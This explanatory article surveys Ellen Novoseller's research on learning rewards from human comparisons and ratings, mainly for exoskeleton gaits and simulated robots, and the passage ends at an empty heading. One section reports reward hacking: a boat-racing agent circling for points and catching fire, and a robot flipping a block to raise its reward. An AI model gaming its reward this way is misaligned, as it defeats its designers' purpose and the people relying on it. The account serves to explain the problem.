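# Ellen Novoseller's research on learning rewards from human preferences

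## Ellen Novoseller's work and the problem of learning a reward from comparisons

Ellen Novoseller, a researcher at the US Army's DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory, works on machines that learn what people want from people's judgements of behaviour. Her field is a branch of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. Ordinarily a designer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, and the system tries to maximise the total. Novoseller mainly studies the case where nobody can write a satisfactory rule, so a person compares two behaviours and reports which is better. This answer is called a *pairwise preference*, and learning to act from such answers, with no reward function given, is called *preference-based reinforcement learning*. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,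 Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the wider family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) back to preference-based reinforcement learning. Developers also use RLHF to train language models.

### Career and stated views

Novoseller earned her doctorate in control and dynamical systems at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) under Yisong Yue and Joel Burdick. Her dissertation, *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2021), which she defended in November 2020, applies preference learning to Atalante, a motorised frame from the French company Wandercraft that supports walking without crutches. She was then a postdoctoral researcher in Ken Goldberg's robotics group at the University of California, Berkeley, where her papers dealt with untangling cables and with robots that learn by imitating a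 human supervisor. She held a second postdoctoral post with Nicholas Waytowich at the Army Research Laboratory before taking her current job there. On her website, she describes her field as "human-guided machine learning".

Novoseller did nearly all of this work in teams, and her role varies. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) presented and mathematically analysed a method for learning from comparisons of whole runs of behaviour. She is first author and lists contributions to the idea, algorithm, theory, simulations and writing. She and Maegan Tucker are joint first authors of *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2020), the prize-winning paper that introduced CoSpar, an algorithm for fitting an exoskeleton's gait to its wearer. Someone else leads most of the later preference papers.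 For instance, she is second author of *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), which deals with feedback from many people at once.

She appears not to have discussed AI risk in any talk or interview, so the only evidence of her views is what she has published. Her website describes algorithms that could "support people in many personalized ways", and her dissertation likewise emphasizes assistive devices that adapt to their users and more independence for people with limited mobility.

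Novoseller comes closest to stating a general position on AI in two papers on military command. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) want people to steer learning algorithms towards "human-desired intent". Novoseller is one of three joint first authors. The team would have AI search large datasets and many possible outcomes, while people apply common sense and resolve ethical dilemmas. They call for *calibrated trust*, so that people neither leave a good system unused through distrust nor misjudge risks through over-trust. The open problems they list include what to do when people's feedback conflicts and how to avoid losing critical information that only a minority provide.

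In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) assume that the most advanced AI systems will be closer to an "alien" intelligence than to an animal one, and that people will have fundamental trouble understanding them. They would therefore leave the final choice among plans to people, who would also control when the system adapts and from which inputs, so that its behaviour stays effective and ethical. Both papers are research agendas without experiments. Novoseller and her colleagues also want commanders to decide faster, which is in tension with relying on people to judge the plans. They propose that the system explain its plans in words or on annotated maps, but whether a hurried officer could catch a bad plan that way is an open question.

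### Why a reward function is hard to write

A reward is easy to define for a board game, where a win can earn one point, but it is much less clear what to count for a comfortable walk or considerate driving. Novoseller and colleagues note that in driving and robotics, users can struggle both to score behaviour numerically and to demonstrate what they want. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes a competition based on the same difficulty. Its organisers chose four Minecraft tasks that they expected to be hard to write a reward function for, described each in plain English, and had people judge the results. Novoseller's team won a research award in the next year's competition, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*.

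She is also first author of *DIP-RL* (2023), a workshop paper on a system that learned to chop trees in Minecraft. The system inferred preferences from human demonstrations and matched human performance on the largest number of logs collected in one episode. Tree chopping is a slightly odd test of the idea because the number of logs would work well as a reward, though some such number was needed to measure success.

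A roughly specified reward can lead to *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that earns a high reward while defeating the designer's purpose. Novoseller recounts a case from OpenAI in which a system learned to play a boat-racing game for points. The boat went round in a large circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other objects, caught fire and never finished the course. In another case, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack blocks and rewarded it for raising the underside of a block, so the robot flipped the block upside down. The dissertation also mentions a robot that might knock over a vase in order to clean a room faster. This failure is slightly different, because the reward may measure cleaning correctly but not account for the vase.

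Novoseller points out that when people score behaviours on a scale, their scores may drift over time, so a seven early in a session may not mean the same as a seven at the end. Comparing behaviours is less demanding. Because walking in an exoskeleton is not intuitive, *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* has wearers compare gaits, which they can do "more easily and reliably" than they can give numbers. Two other kinds of feedback also avoid an open-ended scale. *Ordinal feedback*, or a rating, is a label for a single behaviour from an ordered list, such as bad, neutral or good. *Coactive feedback* is a suggestion for improving the behaviour just shown, such as "take longer steps".

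Each comparison provides little information. A *query*, meaning one request for a human judgement, yields at most one bit when the answer is "A" or "B". Ten error-free answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, which is few when a gait has six adjustable parameters. People also tire, and laboratory time costs money. According to an earlier computer graphics paper cited in the dissertation, more than 50 queries would be unacceptable in a real application.

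Comparisons offer limited protection against reward hacking. Novoseller and colleagues claim only that preferences "could more reliably measure" what a user intends, and that caution seems right. A system that learns from comparisons still estimates the reward function and then maximises it, so an error in the estimate can do the same harm as an error in a handwritten rule. With comparisons, though, the person keeps seeing what the system does. The burning boat would appear in a comparison sooner or later, and the person would presumably prefer the alternative. This helps only when the person sees the faulty behaviour and notices the fault.

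### The model behind a comparison

A learning system can infer a reward function from people's answers only if it assumes something about how they choose those answers. Novoseller and colleagues make two main assumptions.

The first concerns a *trajectory*, one recorded run of behaviour: a situation, an action, the next situation, the next action, and so on for a fixed number of steps. The model supposes that the person attaches a *utility* to each trajectory, a value that nobody observes directly. This utility is the sum of the rewards of the steps:

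u(trajectory) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_h, a_h)

Here s is a situation, a is an action, r is the reward function and h is the number of steps. You get the same total by counting how often each pair of situation and action occurs, multiplying each count by the reward for that pair, and adding the results.

Suppose a delivery robot makes runs of four steps. Its user values a step forward at 1, standing still at 0, and a bump into the furniture at −2. Run A has three steps forward and one bump, so its utility is 3 − 2 = 1. The robot stands still throughout run B, which has a utility of 0.

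Because only the counts matter, a run that starts with a bump has the same value as one that ends with it. A user who judges a run mostly by how it ends would violate this assumption, unless the description of each situation also records what came before. Chhan and colleagues allow for such users in their simulations, using a formula that can give early steps less weight, down to about 37% of the last step's weight in a run of 50 steps. The exoskeleton work with CoSpar does not need the sum, because it treats a whole gait as a single choice with a single utility.

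The second assumption is that the chance of preferring one trajectory depends only on the *difference* in utility. The larger the gap, the more reliable the answer. A common way to make this exact is the logistic formula, also called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / c))

The positive number c sets the amount of *preference noise*, the random error in the user's answers. Runs A and B differ by 1 in reward. The user picks the better run about 73% of the time with c = 1, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731, and about 52.5% of the time with c = 10.

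| Difference in utility | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 73.1% |

The right-hand column is hard to learn from. In a thousand comparisons with a difference of 1, the better run would win about 525, and a fair coin would land heads at least that many times about 6% of the time.

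A difference of 10 with c = 10 gives the same percentage as a difference of 1 with c = 1, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. They also cannot show whether every step deserves an extra half point, because all runs have the same length and the extra points cancel out. Neither ambiguity matters for choosing how to act, because neither changes which behaviour is best.

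Chhan and colleagues write the same formula with a "rationality constant" β, which is 1/c. Answers are random at β = 0 and become error-free as β approaches infinity. The theoretical analysis in the Dueling Posterior Sampling paper instead uses a straight line, with the probability equal to ½ plus a constant times the difference. This makes the mathematics easier but works only over a limited range of differences, outside which the probability would fall below 0 or rise above 1. Real people depart from all of these curves, sometimes systematically.

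### From answers back to rewards

The formula predicts answers from utilities, but a learning system has to infer utilities from answers. One way is to fit a *reward model*, an estimate of the reward function, so that it gives high probability to the answers people gave. Chhan and colleagues use a neural network for this and penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer. If the network gives a 73% probability that the person will choose run A, the penalty is 0.31 if they choose A and 1.31 if they choose B. Training adjusts the estimated rewards to reduce this penalty.

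Dueling Posterior Sampling and CoSpar maintain a *posterior*, a probability distribution over possible utility functions given the feedback so far, rather than a single best estimate. If a wearer has repeatedly preferred long steps to short ones, for example, the posterior puts most of its probability on utility functions that favour long steps. In *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, the system draws one utility function from this distribution and acts as if it were true. While the posterior is wide, the draws differ a good deal, so the system tries varied behaviour. The draws become more similar as feedback accumulates.

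Trajectories add a further difficulty because the user who prefers run A to run B judges eight steps with one answer. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which situations and actions account for the overall judgement, such as whether run A won because of its steps forward or because of its bump.

One approach Novoseller and colleagues use is Bayesian linear regression, which treats each answer as a noisy measurement of the difference in utility between the two runs. From the answers and the number of times each kind of step occurred in each run, the system estimates the reward for each kind. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. After the first answer, the estimate for a step forward goes up, but the estimate for a bump also goes up, by a third as much, because run A contained three steps forward and one bump. Now the user compares run A with a run C of three steps forward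 and one standing still, and prefers C. The steps forward cancel, so this answer gives information only about bumping versus standing still, and the estimate for a bump drops below zero. Two answers were enough to tell the three kinds of step apart here, but only because the second pair of runs happened to differ just in bumping and standing still.

*Regret* is the total utility lost during learning, compared with always behaving optimally. Novoseller and colleagues count both runs in each comparison. The robot's best possible run, four steps forward, has utility 4, so showing the user runs A and B adds 3 + 4 = 7 to the regret. To limit regret, a system must try enough new behaviour that it doesn't risk settling permanently on a poor one, but it must also stop experimenting eventually. Regret suits exoskeletons because someone has to walk in every bad gait. Where trials are easy to simulate,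 as in much of the work on computer games, researchers have more often tried to minimise the number of queries.

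## Choosing what to show the person, and how few comparisons suffice

A system that learns from comparisons needs human answers, physical trials and often simulated steps, and reducing one usually means using more of another. Novoseller and colleagues designed Dueling Posterior Sampling for cases where running a trial takes as much effort as getting an answer, such as when a robot works with a person whose reactions nobody can simulate well.

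### Dueling Posterior Sampling

The algorithm keeps one posterior over the rewards and another over the *dynamics*, meaning the probability of each next situation after each action. Every round has four steps:

1. Draw one model of the dynamics and one set of rewards, and compute the best *policy* for them, a policy being a rule for which action to take in each situation.
2. Make two fresh draws and compute a second policy in the same way.
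3. Run both policies and ask the user which run was better.
4. Update the dynamics from the observed transitions and the rewards from the answer.

The system selects each policy with a probability equal to the chance, given the data so far, that it is the best one. The user therefore mostly sees behaviour that could plausibly be optimal, and rarely sees bad behaviour that the system tries only to gain information. Learning the dynamics is the easy part, because the system observes every transition.

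For the rewards, Novoseller and colleagues use the regression introduced above. Let x be the difference in visit counts, the second run minus the first, and let y be +½ if the user prefers the second run and −½ if the user prefers the first. Then

M = λI + Σ x xᵀ

estimate = M⁻¹ Σ y x

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ, which is at least 1, keeps the estimates near zero while there are few answers. The system draws its rewards from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with covariance M⁻¹ times a scaling factor.

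Suppose there are only two kinds of step. The second run has one more step of the first kind and one fewer of the second kind, so x = (1, −1), and the user prefers it, so y = ½. With λ = 1, M has 2 on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its inverse has ⅔ on the diagonal and ⅓ elsewhere, and the estimate is (1/6, −1/6).

The estimated gap between the two rewards is ⅓. Under the straight-line choice model with a constant of 1, the predicted probability that the user prefers such a run is now ½ + ⅓, or about 83%. That is a strong prediction from one answer, but the posterior is still wide. Before scaling, the variance of the difference between the two rewards falls from 2 to ⅔, and ten such comparisons would reduce it to about 0.1. The variance of their sum stays at 2 after any number of comparisons, because adding the same amount to every step's reward cancels out when runs are compared.

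These variances depend on what the user compares, not on the answer. If both runs contain the same steps, x is zero and the system learns nothing about the rewards. This happens more often as learning proceeds and the two draws grow alike. It does not worsen regret, because the user sees the best known behaviour twice, but it wastes an answer. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) compare the newest policy with the previous one instead of drawing both runs from the same policy. Their algorithm also draws several possible reward functions and asks the user only if their estimates of the difference between the two runs vary enough.

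### What the regret result guarantees

Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected regret of Dueling Posterior Sampling grows at the asymptotic rate

S√(2AT log A)

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and T the number of steps taken. Four times as many steps only double this figure, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. To their knowledge it was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The proof bounds the ratio between the squared regret of a round and the information that the round yields about the best policy. A costly round must therefore be informative, and there is only so much to learn about which policy is best.

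The result holds only in the limit of long learning, because the proof relies on the estimated dynamics converging to the true ones. It also requires finite sets of situations and actions and the straight-line choice model. The formula is weak for realistic numbers of questions. The choice model limits the loss to 1 per comparison, so the total can never exceed the number of comparisons. In a problem with six situations, two actions and runs of 50 steps, the formula improves on that limit only after about 10,000 comparisons, more than any exoskeleton wearer will make. The theorem is a reason to think the method eventually works, but experiments have to show whether it works quickly.

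Novoseller and colleagues ran three sets of simulations, with 100 runs of each algorithm. The first used RiverSwim, which has six situations and two actions, and where a small, easily found reward draws the system away from a larger one. The second used randomly generated problems with ten situations and five actions. The third used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A program stood in for the user. It compared total rewards that the learning system could not see, and it made random errors.

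Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat EPMC, an older preference-based algorithm that explores by sometimes acting at random. It was also competitive with a posterior sampling method that received the true reward at every step. Replacing the linear regression with Gaussian processes often gave the best results, although the regret proof does not cover them. The next part of the exoskeleton work also uses Gaussian processes.

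Most versions did better in RiverSwim with slightly noisy answers (c = 1 in the logistic formula) than with almost error-free ones (c = 0.001). Novoseller and colleagues explain that the system has more trouble escaping the tempting small reward when the answers are nearly noiseless. An example in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) suggests a possible reason. One policy earns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, yet a user who never errs prefers the second 90% of the time. If the user errs more often when the gap in reward is small, the answers carry information about the gap's size that error-free answers lack, and the rare large win counts for more. Under the straight-line model with a constant of ½, the first policy wins 54.5% of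 comparisons.

### Guarantees for a limited number of comparisons

Xu and colleagues gave the first guarantees that hold after a finite number of comparisons. They object that the time Dueling Posterior Sampling's estimates need to converge might grow exponentially with the length of a run, and that its computations are practical only when there are few situations. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, steering the system to each situation in turn and finding the best action there through repeated comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as H²SA/ε², where H is the length of a run, S is the number of situations and A is the number of actions, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons.

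They count steps and comparisons separately because comparisons are usually harder to get. A second version of the algorithm needs about H/ε times fewer steps but about S/H times more comparisons. Someone with a fast simulator and an impatient user would choose the first version.

On random problems with 20 situations, the algorithm beat Dueling Posterior Sampling by more than two standard deviations. The comparison somewhat favoured the new algorithm, because Xu and colleagues scored the final policy after a fixed number of runs, while Dueling Posterior Sampling is designed to limit losses during those runs.

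Both of these methods treat every situation separately, which is impractical when a situation includes a continuous quantity such as a joint angle. Wu and Sun handle larger problems by assuming that rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, and they prove a near-optimal trade-off between regret and the number of questions. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) goes further by using a *kernel*, a function that measures how alike two situations and actions are, so that the system can apply what it learns about one to similar ones. The method uses the logistic choice model and one answer per pair of runs, and its running time is polynomial in the number of comparisons. Regret still grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. This result removes the main restrictions on the 2019 theorem but still assumes that the rewards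 of the steps add up.

The guaranteed bound on average regret can fall very slowly as the number of comparisons grows. The rate depends on how smooth the reward and dynamics are relative to the number of dimensions, which Pavlovic and colleagues express as a number β greater than 1. At β = 2, the bound falls with the twelfth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many. For extremely smooth problems, this factor approaches four. It is an open question whether a better algorithm could achieve the best possible rate.

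In the logistic model, when two runs differ greatly in utility, nearly everyone gives the same answer, so the answers are little help in estimating the size of the difference. Both bounds include a constant that accounts for this effect. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1 and a run has ten steps, the constant is about 22,000.

### CoSpar and the step length

The exoskeleton experiments needed far fewer answers than these bounds suggest, partly because they posed an easier problem. CoSpar, from *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, chooses among gaits that engineers computed in advance, so it doesn't have to learn dynamics or work out which parts of a run led to the person's preference. Its posterior is a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions in which similar gaits tend to have similar utilities, so an opinion about 12-centimetre steps also shifts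 the estimate for 13-centimetre steps.

The algorithm picks a gait by posterior sampling, and the wearer walks with it and compares it with the previous one. Reusing the previous trial nearly doubles the number of comparisons, because 20 walks yield 19 instead of the ten that separate pairs would yield. The team chose this design because users had difficulty remembering more than two trials at once.

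CoSpar also lets the wearer suggest a better gait, which is called coactive feedback. It records each suggestion as a comparison in which the suggested gait is preferred to the gait just walked. This saves a physical trial, but the wearer has not felt the suggested gait and may be wrong about it, so the algorithm can give these comparisons less weight. In simulations with 100 random utility functions of two parameters, suggestions sped up learning in every configuration.

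Three able-bodied people then tried the method in the Atalante exoskeleton. CoSpar chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, and each person completed 20 trials. After five trials, the model had narrowed the preferred lengths to a fairly small range. At the end, each person walked with the gaits that had the highest and lowest estimated utility and one in between, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked the gaits in the same order as the estimated utilities.

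Random rankings would match the model's for all three people with probability 1 in 216, so the model had very likely learned something about their preferences. The test was lenient, though, because someone can easily tell the best-rated gait from the worst-rated one even if a neighbouring step length would have been better than either. One of the three people repeated the procedure for step length with step duration and for step length with step width, again with 20 trials each, and the rankings agreed with the model both times.

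### LineCoSpar and six parameters

CoSpar recalculates its estimates for every available gait after each trial. With ten values for each of six parameters, there are a million gaits, and the calculation requires a matrix with a million rows and columns. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) found CoSpar inconveniently slow with four parameters and unworkable with five or more.

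Their algorithm, LineCoSpar, searches along one line at a time. Each line passes in a random direction through the gait that currently has the highest estimated utility, so several parameters usually change together. The algorithm updates its estimates only for evenly spaced points on that line and for gaits that already have feedback. With ten points per line, this is at most 68 gaits by the 30th trial. It then samples a utility function over these gaits, and the wearer tries the one that scores highest. Novoseller lists contributions to the conception, the algorithm and the exoskeleton experiments, and she mentored the simulation work.

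Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials in about an hour. LineCoSpar adjusted step length, duration, width and maximum height, along with two pelvis angles. Each volunteer could give up to 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. The team then began a validation phase without announcing it, in which each volunteer compared the gait with the highest estimated utility to four random ones.

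Four volunteers preferred the algorithm's choice all four times, one preferred it three times and one only once. The total of 20 out of 24 is encouraging after only 30 trials each, but random gaits are a weak baseline. A gait chosen by an experienced operator would have been a harder test. Four comparisons are also too few to tell whether the model was wrong about the volunteer who preferred its choice only once or whether that person's answers were erratic.

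The volunteers' preferences differed enough to justify asking them. Tucker and colleagues checked whether simple measures of stability could have predicted those preferences. A measure that favours dynamic walking correctly predicted all of one volunteer's preferences but only 12.5% of another's, while an opposing measure predicted all of the second volunteer's.

### Rehearsing behaviour in a learned model

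With both exoskeleton algorithms, someone has to walk in a gait before giving feedback on it, except when the wearer suggests a gait. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* by first training a neural network to predict what each action will do. Their system, MoP-RL, then plans with this learned model and shows the user predicted runs that the robot has never carried out. If the predictions were accurate, a user could reject a dangerous movement before it happened. Novoseller is the third of the paper's four authors.

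To plan, MoP-RL generates many random action sequences, keeps those with the highest estimated reward, generates new ones near them and repeats. The discarded sequences are useful because they give the user clearly different runs to compare. From this pool, the system picks the pairs with the highest expected *information gain*, meaning those whose answers should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. ROIAL, a later exoskeleton algorithm, also selects queries by information gain.

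Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a strong method that learns without a model of the dynamics. Both methods received the same number of comparisons. The table shows the number of whole runs in the simulated environment, using the best PEBBLE result for each task and MoP-RL without demonstrations.

| Task | Comparisons | Method | Runs before reward learning | Runs during reward learning | Result |
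|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Robot arm scratching an itch | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | average reward −46.1 |
| Robot arm scratching an itch | 80 | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | average reward −26.9 |

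In the first maze, MoP-RL used 30 runs where PEBBLE used 200, but with preparation included the totals are 1,030 and 350. Liu and colleagues point out that the same dynamics model can serve many users, which spreads the preparation runs across them. If PEBBLE had to repeat its preparation for every user, MoP-RL would need fewer total runs from the fourth user on. If PEBBLE also prepared only once, MoP-RL would need fewer from the sixth.

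A few demonstrations also helped. The system imitates them inside the learned model with increasing random error and assumes that the noisier imitations are worse, which produces comparisons without any human answers. Two demonstrations cut the runs needed in the first maze from 30 to 18, and ten raised success in the image maze from 25% to 69%. All the other comparisons came from a program that never made mistakes and skipped pairs that were nearly equal, so the method has not been tested with real users.

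Novoseller also worked on limiting how often a robot asks for a more demanding kind of help, in which a person takes over its controls. In ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot learning by imitation requests a takeover when its situation is unfamiliar or it is likely to fail, at a rate the supervisor sets in advance. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained robot succeeded unaided in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a robot trained with the supervisor deciding when to step in. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the supervisor less often during training, but the supervisor had to perform about twice as many actions per episode.

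## Ratings compared with pairwise preferences

Someone who compares two bad gaits can say which is better, but not that both are bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), White, Wu and colleagues treat this as a serious weakness of pairwise preferences. The answers don't show how far the system still is from what the user wants, so the system may settle on mediocre behaviour. Novoseller is the third of the paper's six authors.

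Ratings can also carry more information than comparisons. A comparison yields at most 1 bit, while a label from r ordered categories yields up to log₂ r bits, or 2 bits for four categories. A label yields the full 2 bits only if all four categories are equally likely. If 70% of behaviours are bad and 10% fall into each of the other three categories, even a rater who never errs provides only about 1.36 bits per label. Ratings therefore lose part of their advantage early in training, when most behaviours are bad.

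### ROIAL and the thresholds behind a label

*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), on which Novoseller is the fourth of nine authors, uses both ratings and pairwise preferences with the Atalante exoskeleton. After each trial, the wearer labels the gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and can also compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" means the wearer feels unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait.

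The model assumes that thresholds divide the range of utilities into categories. For a gait with utility f, the probability of label y is

P(y) = g((b_y − f) / c) − g((b_{y−1} − f) / c)

Here b_{y−1} and b_y are the thresholds below and above the category, c is the amount of noise, and g is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, and c is 0.5. A wearer would label a gait with a utility of 0.5 as neutral 46% of the time, good 27%, bad 22% and very bad 5%. Comparisons add detail because they can show which of two gaits with the same label the wearer prefers.

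ROIAL also uses the lowest threshold, b₁, to avoid very bad gaits. It considers a gait only if

estimated utility + λ × standard deviation > b₁

A positive λ favors including uncertain gaits, and a negative λ favors excluding them. If b₁ is −1, the wearer might have to try a gait with an estimate of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 1 when λ is 0.45, but not when λ is −0.45.

Li and colleagues give λ as −0.45 for their main simulations and 0.45 for the trial with people. Bıyık's dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), repeats both values, but he co-authored the ROIAL paper and this part of the dissertation follows it closely. The sign of one value may be a misprint. If both are right, the rule was more permissive for people than for the simulated users. The simulations produced more very bad gaits as λ rose, so the good results at −0.45 do not show that the trial's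 setting protected wearers equally well.

### Why informative questions can be easy ones

Like MoP-RL, ROIAL selects queries by expected information gain, here from among the permitted gaits:

information gain = system's uncertainty about the answer − user's expected uncertainty about the answer

Suppose the system assigns equal probability to two utility functions. Under one, the wearer would prefer gait A to gait B 95% of the time, and under the other, 5% of the time. The system's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, but the wearer would be fairly sure in either case, with an uncertainty of only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. If the two probabilities were 60% and 40%, the system would be just as unsure, but the wearer would be almost as unsure, and the gain would be only 0.03 bits. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the system cannot predict but the wearer is fairly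 sure of.

Bıyık tested this with comparisons rather than ratings in two simulated tasks (15 people) and on a physical robot arm (12 people). Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by an older rule, in mixed order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In another study, also without ratings, ten people taught a robot a version of mini golf. The system predicted 74% of their answers to new questions after 15 comparisons chosen by information gain, and 62% after 15 random ones.

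The posterior sampling in CoSpar mostly shows gaits that might be the best. Information gain suits a researcher who wants to know how utility changes across all acceptable gaits, which also requires feedback on mediocre ones and leaves less detail near the optimum. *POLAR* (2022), a software toolbox, supports both goals and lets the user choose between them through the sampling strategy.

In *User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion*, Li (2026) describes two people with paraplegia whose utility landscapes looked similar after two hours with ROIAL. A further session with LineCoSpar found different best gaits, at 74 steps a minute for one person and 80 for the other.

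### The ROIAL trial

The original trial involved three non-disabled people and 1,750 gaits, which varied in step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. Each person completed 30 training trials, covering less than 2% of the gaits, and then 10 validation trials without knowing that the validation phase had begun. The validation gaits were all new, and the team left out any that the model predicted would be very bad.

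Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's label. With four categories, this is a lenient standard, because a program that always predicted "neutral" would meet it for every gait except those the wearer called "very bad".

According to the estimated landscapes, all three people strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or the least pelvis pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Step duration and pelvis roll seemed to matter most to the two experienced users, and pelvis pitch to the newcomer. With only one newcomer, this difference may not be due to experience.

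Li and colleagues found the labels very noisy and suggest that experience and the order of the gaits may have affected them. They had expected noisy labels and, in their simulations, made them five times as noisy as comparisons, because the wearer must remember all previous gaits to label consistently but only the last two to compare.

### Learning from ratings alone

In White and colleagues' method, a person watches one short clip at a time and gives it one of n ratings instead of comparing it with another clip. As with comparisons, a neural network estimates the reward for each step, and the sum of these rewards is the clip's estimated *return*. The system then rescales the returns so that the lowest among the rated clips is 0 and the highest is 1.

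The system also sets the boundaries between "bad", "neutral" and "good" returns so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there. If someone rates five clips bad, three neutral and two good, the first boundary lies halfway between the fifth- and sixth-lowest estimated returns, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. Strict and generous raters therefore get different boundaries. This step matches only the number of clips in each class, and training then adjusts the rewards so that the right clips fall into each one.

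For a clip with rescaled return R, the probability of rating i is

Q(i) = exp(−k(R − B_i)(R − B_{i+1})) / Σ_j exp(−k(R − B_j)(R − B_{j+1}))

B_i and B_{i+1} are the boundaries of class i, and a larger k means less noisy ratings. The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. With inner boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8, a return of 0.6 and k = 30, the probabilities are 88% for neutral, 8% for bad and 4% for good. With k = 1, the three probabilities are nearly equal. Training uses the same logarithmic penalty as for comparisons.

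With two classes, "good" and "bad", separated by a boundary B, the probability of "good" simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−k(R − B))). This is the logistic formula for comparisons with the boundary in place of the second option, so the rater is in effect comparing each clip with a fixed standard.

White and colleagues first tested the method with error-free simulated feedback, using 1,000 answers for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, and 2,000 for Quadruped, a four-legged one. In Walker, performance improved with more rating classes, and ratings beat comparisons when there were five or six classes. In Quadruped, ratings beat comparisons when there were two or three classes, but performance got worse with more. The researchers suspect this decline came from the evenly spaced class boundaries they used to generate the simulated ratings.

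Later results do not settle how many classes are best. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same method as a baseline with three to six classes. As the number of classes increased, the average return rose from 633 to 798 in Walker and fell from 454 to 200 in Quadruped, matching the earlier pattern. But Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report better results in Quadruped with six classes than with two (478 against 149 at k = 1).

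### The user study

White and colleagues then recruited 20 people without expertise in the tasks. Seven taught a simulated running robot called Cheetah, seven taught Swimmer, and six taught a one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons a minute.

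A rating took less time than a comparison, but a comparison covers two clips, and participants judged about 17.4 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. The study also used only two rating classes, so neither kind of answer could carry more than 1 bit of information, and the study did not test the argument that ratings carry more. Using two classes may have put ratings at a disadvantage. When one of the authors rated Cheetah clips with two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight.

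Averaged over all seven people in each task, ratings did about as well as comparisons in Cheetah and better in Swimmer. One Cheetah run using ratings ended with a reward below −10, while every other run in the two tasks ended above zero. The team suggests that some participants misunderstood the task, and it analysed the three best users in each task separately. Ratings did clearly better in this analysis, but choosing people by their results leaves out those for whom a method works badly, and this analysis left out more than half the people in each task.

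The expert results also favour ratings, but the expert was one of the paper's authors and completed only one run per method in each task. The backflip had no score, so the team judged videos of the best results and preferred the backflip learned from ratings.

Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging than comparing, and felt more successful at it, but they liked the two methods equally. White and colleagues give less weight to the question about liking because it is subjective, though the questions about effort and frustration are subjective too. They also mention a participant who preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. The study gives fairly good evidence that two-class ratings are quicker and feel easier, but only weak evidence that they produce better behaviour.

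### Are comparisons more reliable?

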